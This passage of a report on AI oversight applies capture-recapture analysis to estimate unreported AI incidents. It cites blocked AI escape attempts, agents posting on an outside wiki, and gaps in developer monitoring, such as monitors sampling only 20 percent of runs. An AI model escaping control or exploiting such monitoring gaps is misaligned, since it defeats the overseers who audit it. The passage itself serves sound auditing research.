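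Another remedy is to merge sources that share information. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two closely linked sets of official death records and compared them with church records. For AI, analysts could treat all the overseers that share reports as one source and compare their findings with those of people outside the group, such as the researchers who found the agents' posts on the German wiki. Analysts could also use the log of transfers to remove any finding that began with a shared report.

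None of this works for incidents that outsiders cannot find. Suppose 100 incidents leave outside traces and 200 don't, and developers report 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Other people find 30, including 12 that developers also reported. The formula gives 50 × 30 ÷ 12 = 125, but the true total is 300. Blocked escape attempts mostly leave no outside traces, so the method would miss a large share of the events that a chilling effect is most likely to hide.

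Someone has to look inside the company to check whether it reports its near misses. An auditor could examine a random sample of test runs, identify the near misses, and check how many the developer had reported. But the developer's own records may be incomplete. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

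Capture-recapture might also help estimate these gaps if a company has two separate ways of noticing trouble. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so staff reports and monitoring alerts could serve as the two sources. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, but only with synthetic data. On a real network, staff often investigate because an alert went off, so an auditor would first have to identify the incidents that staff noticed without an alert.
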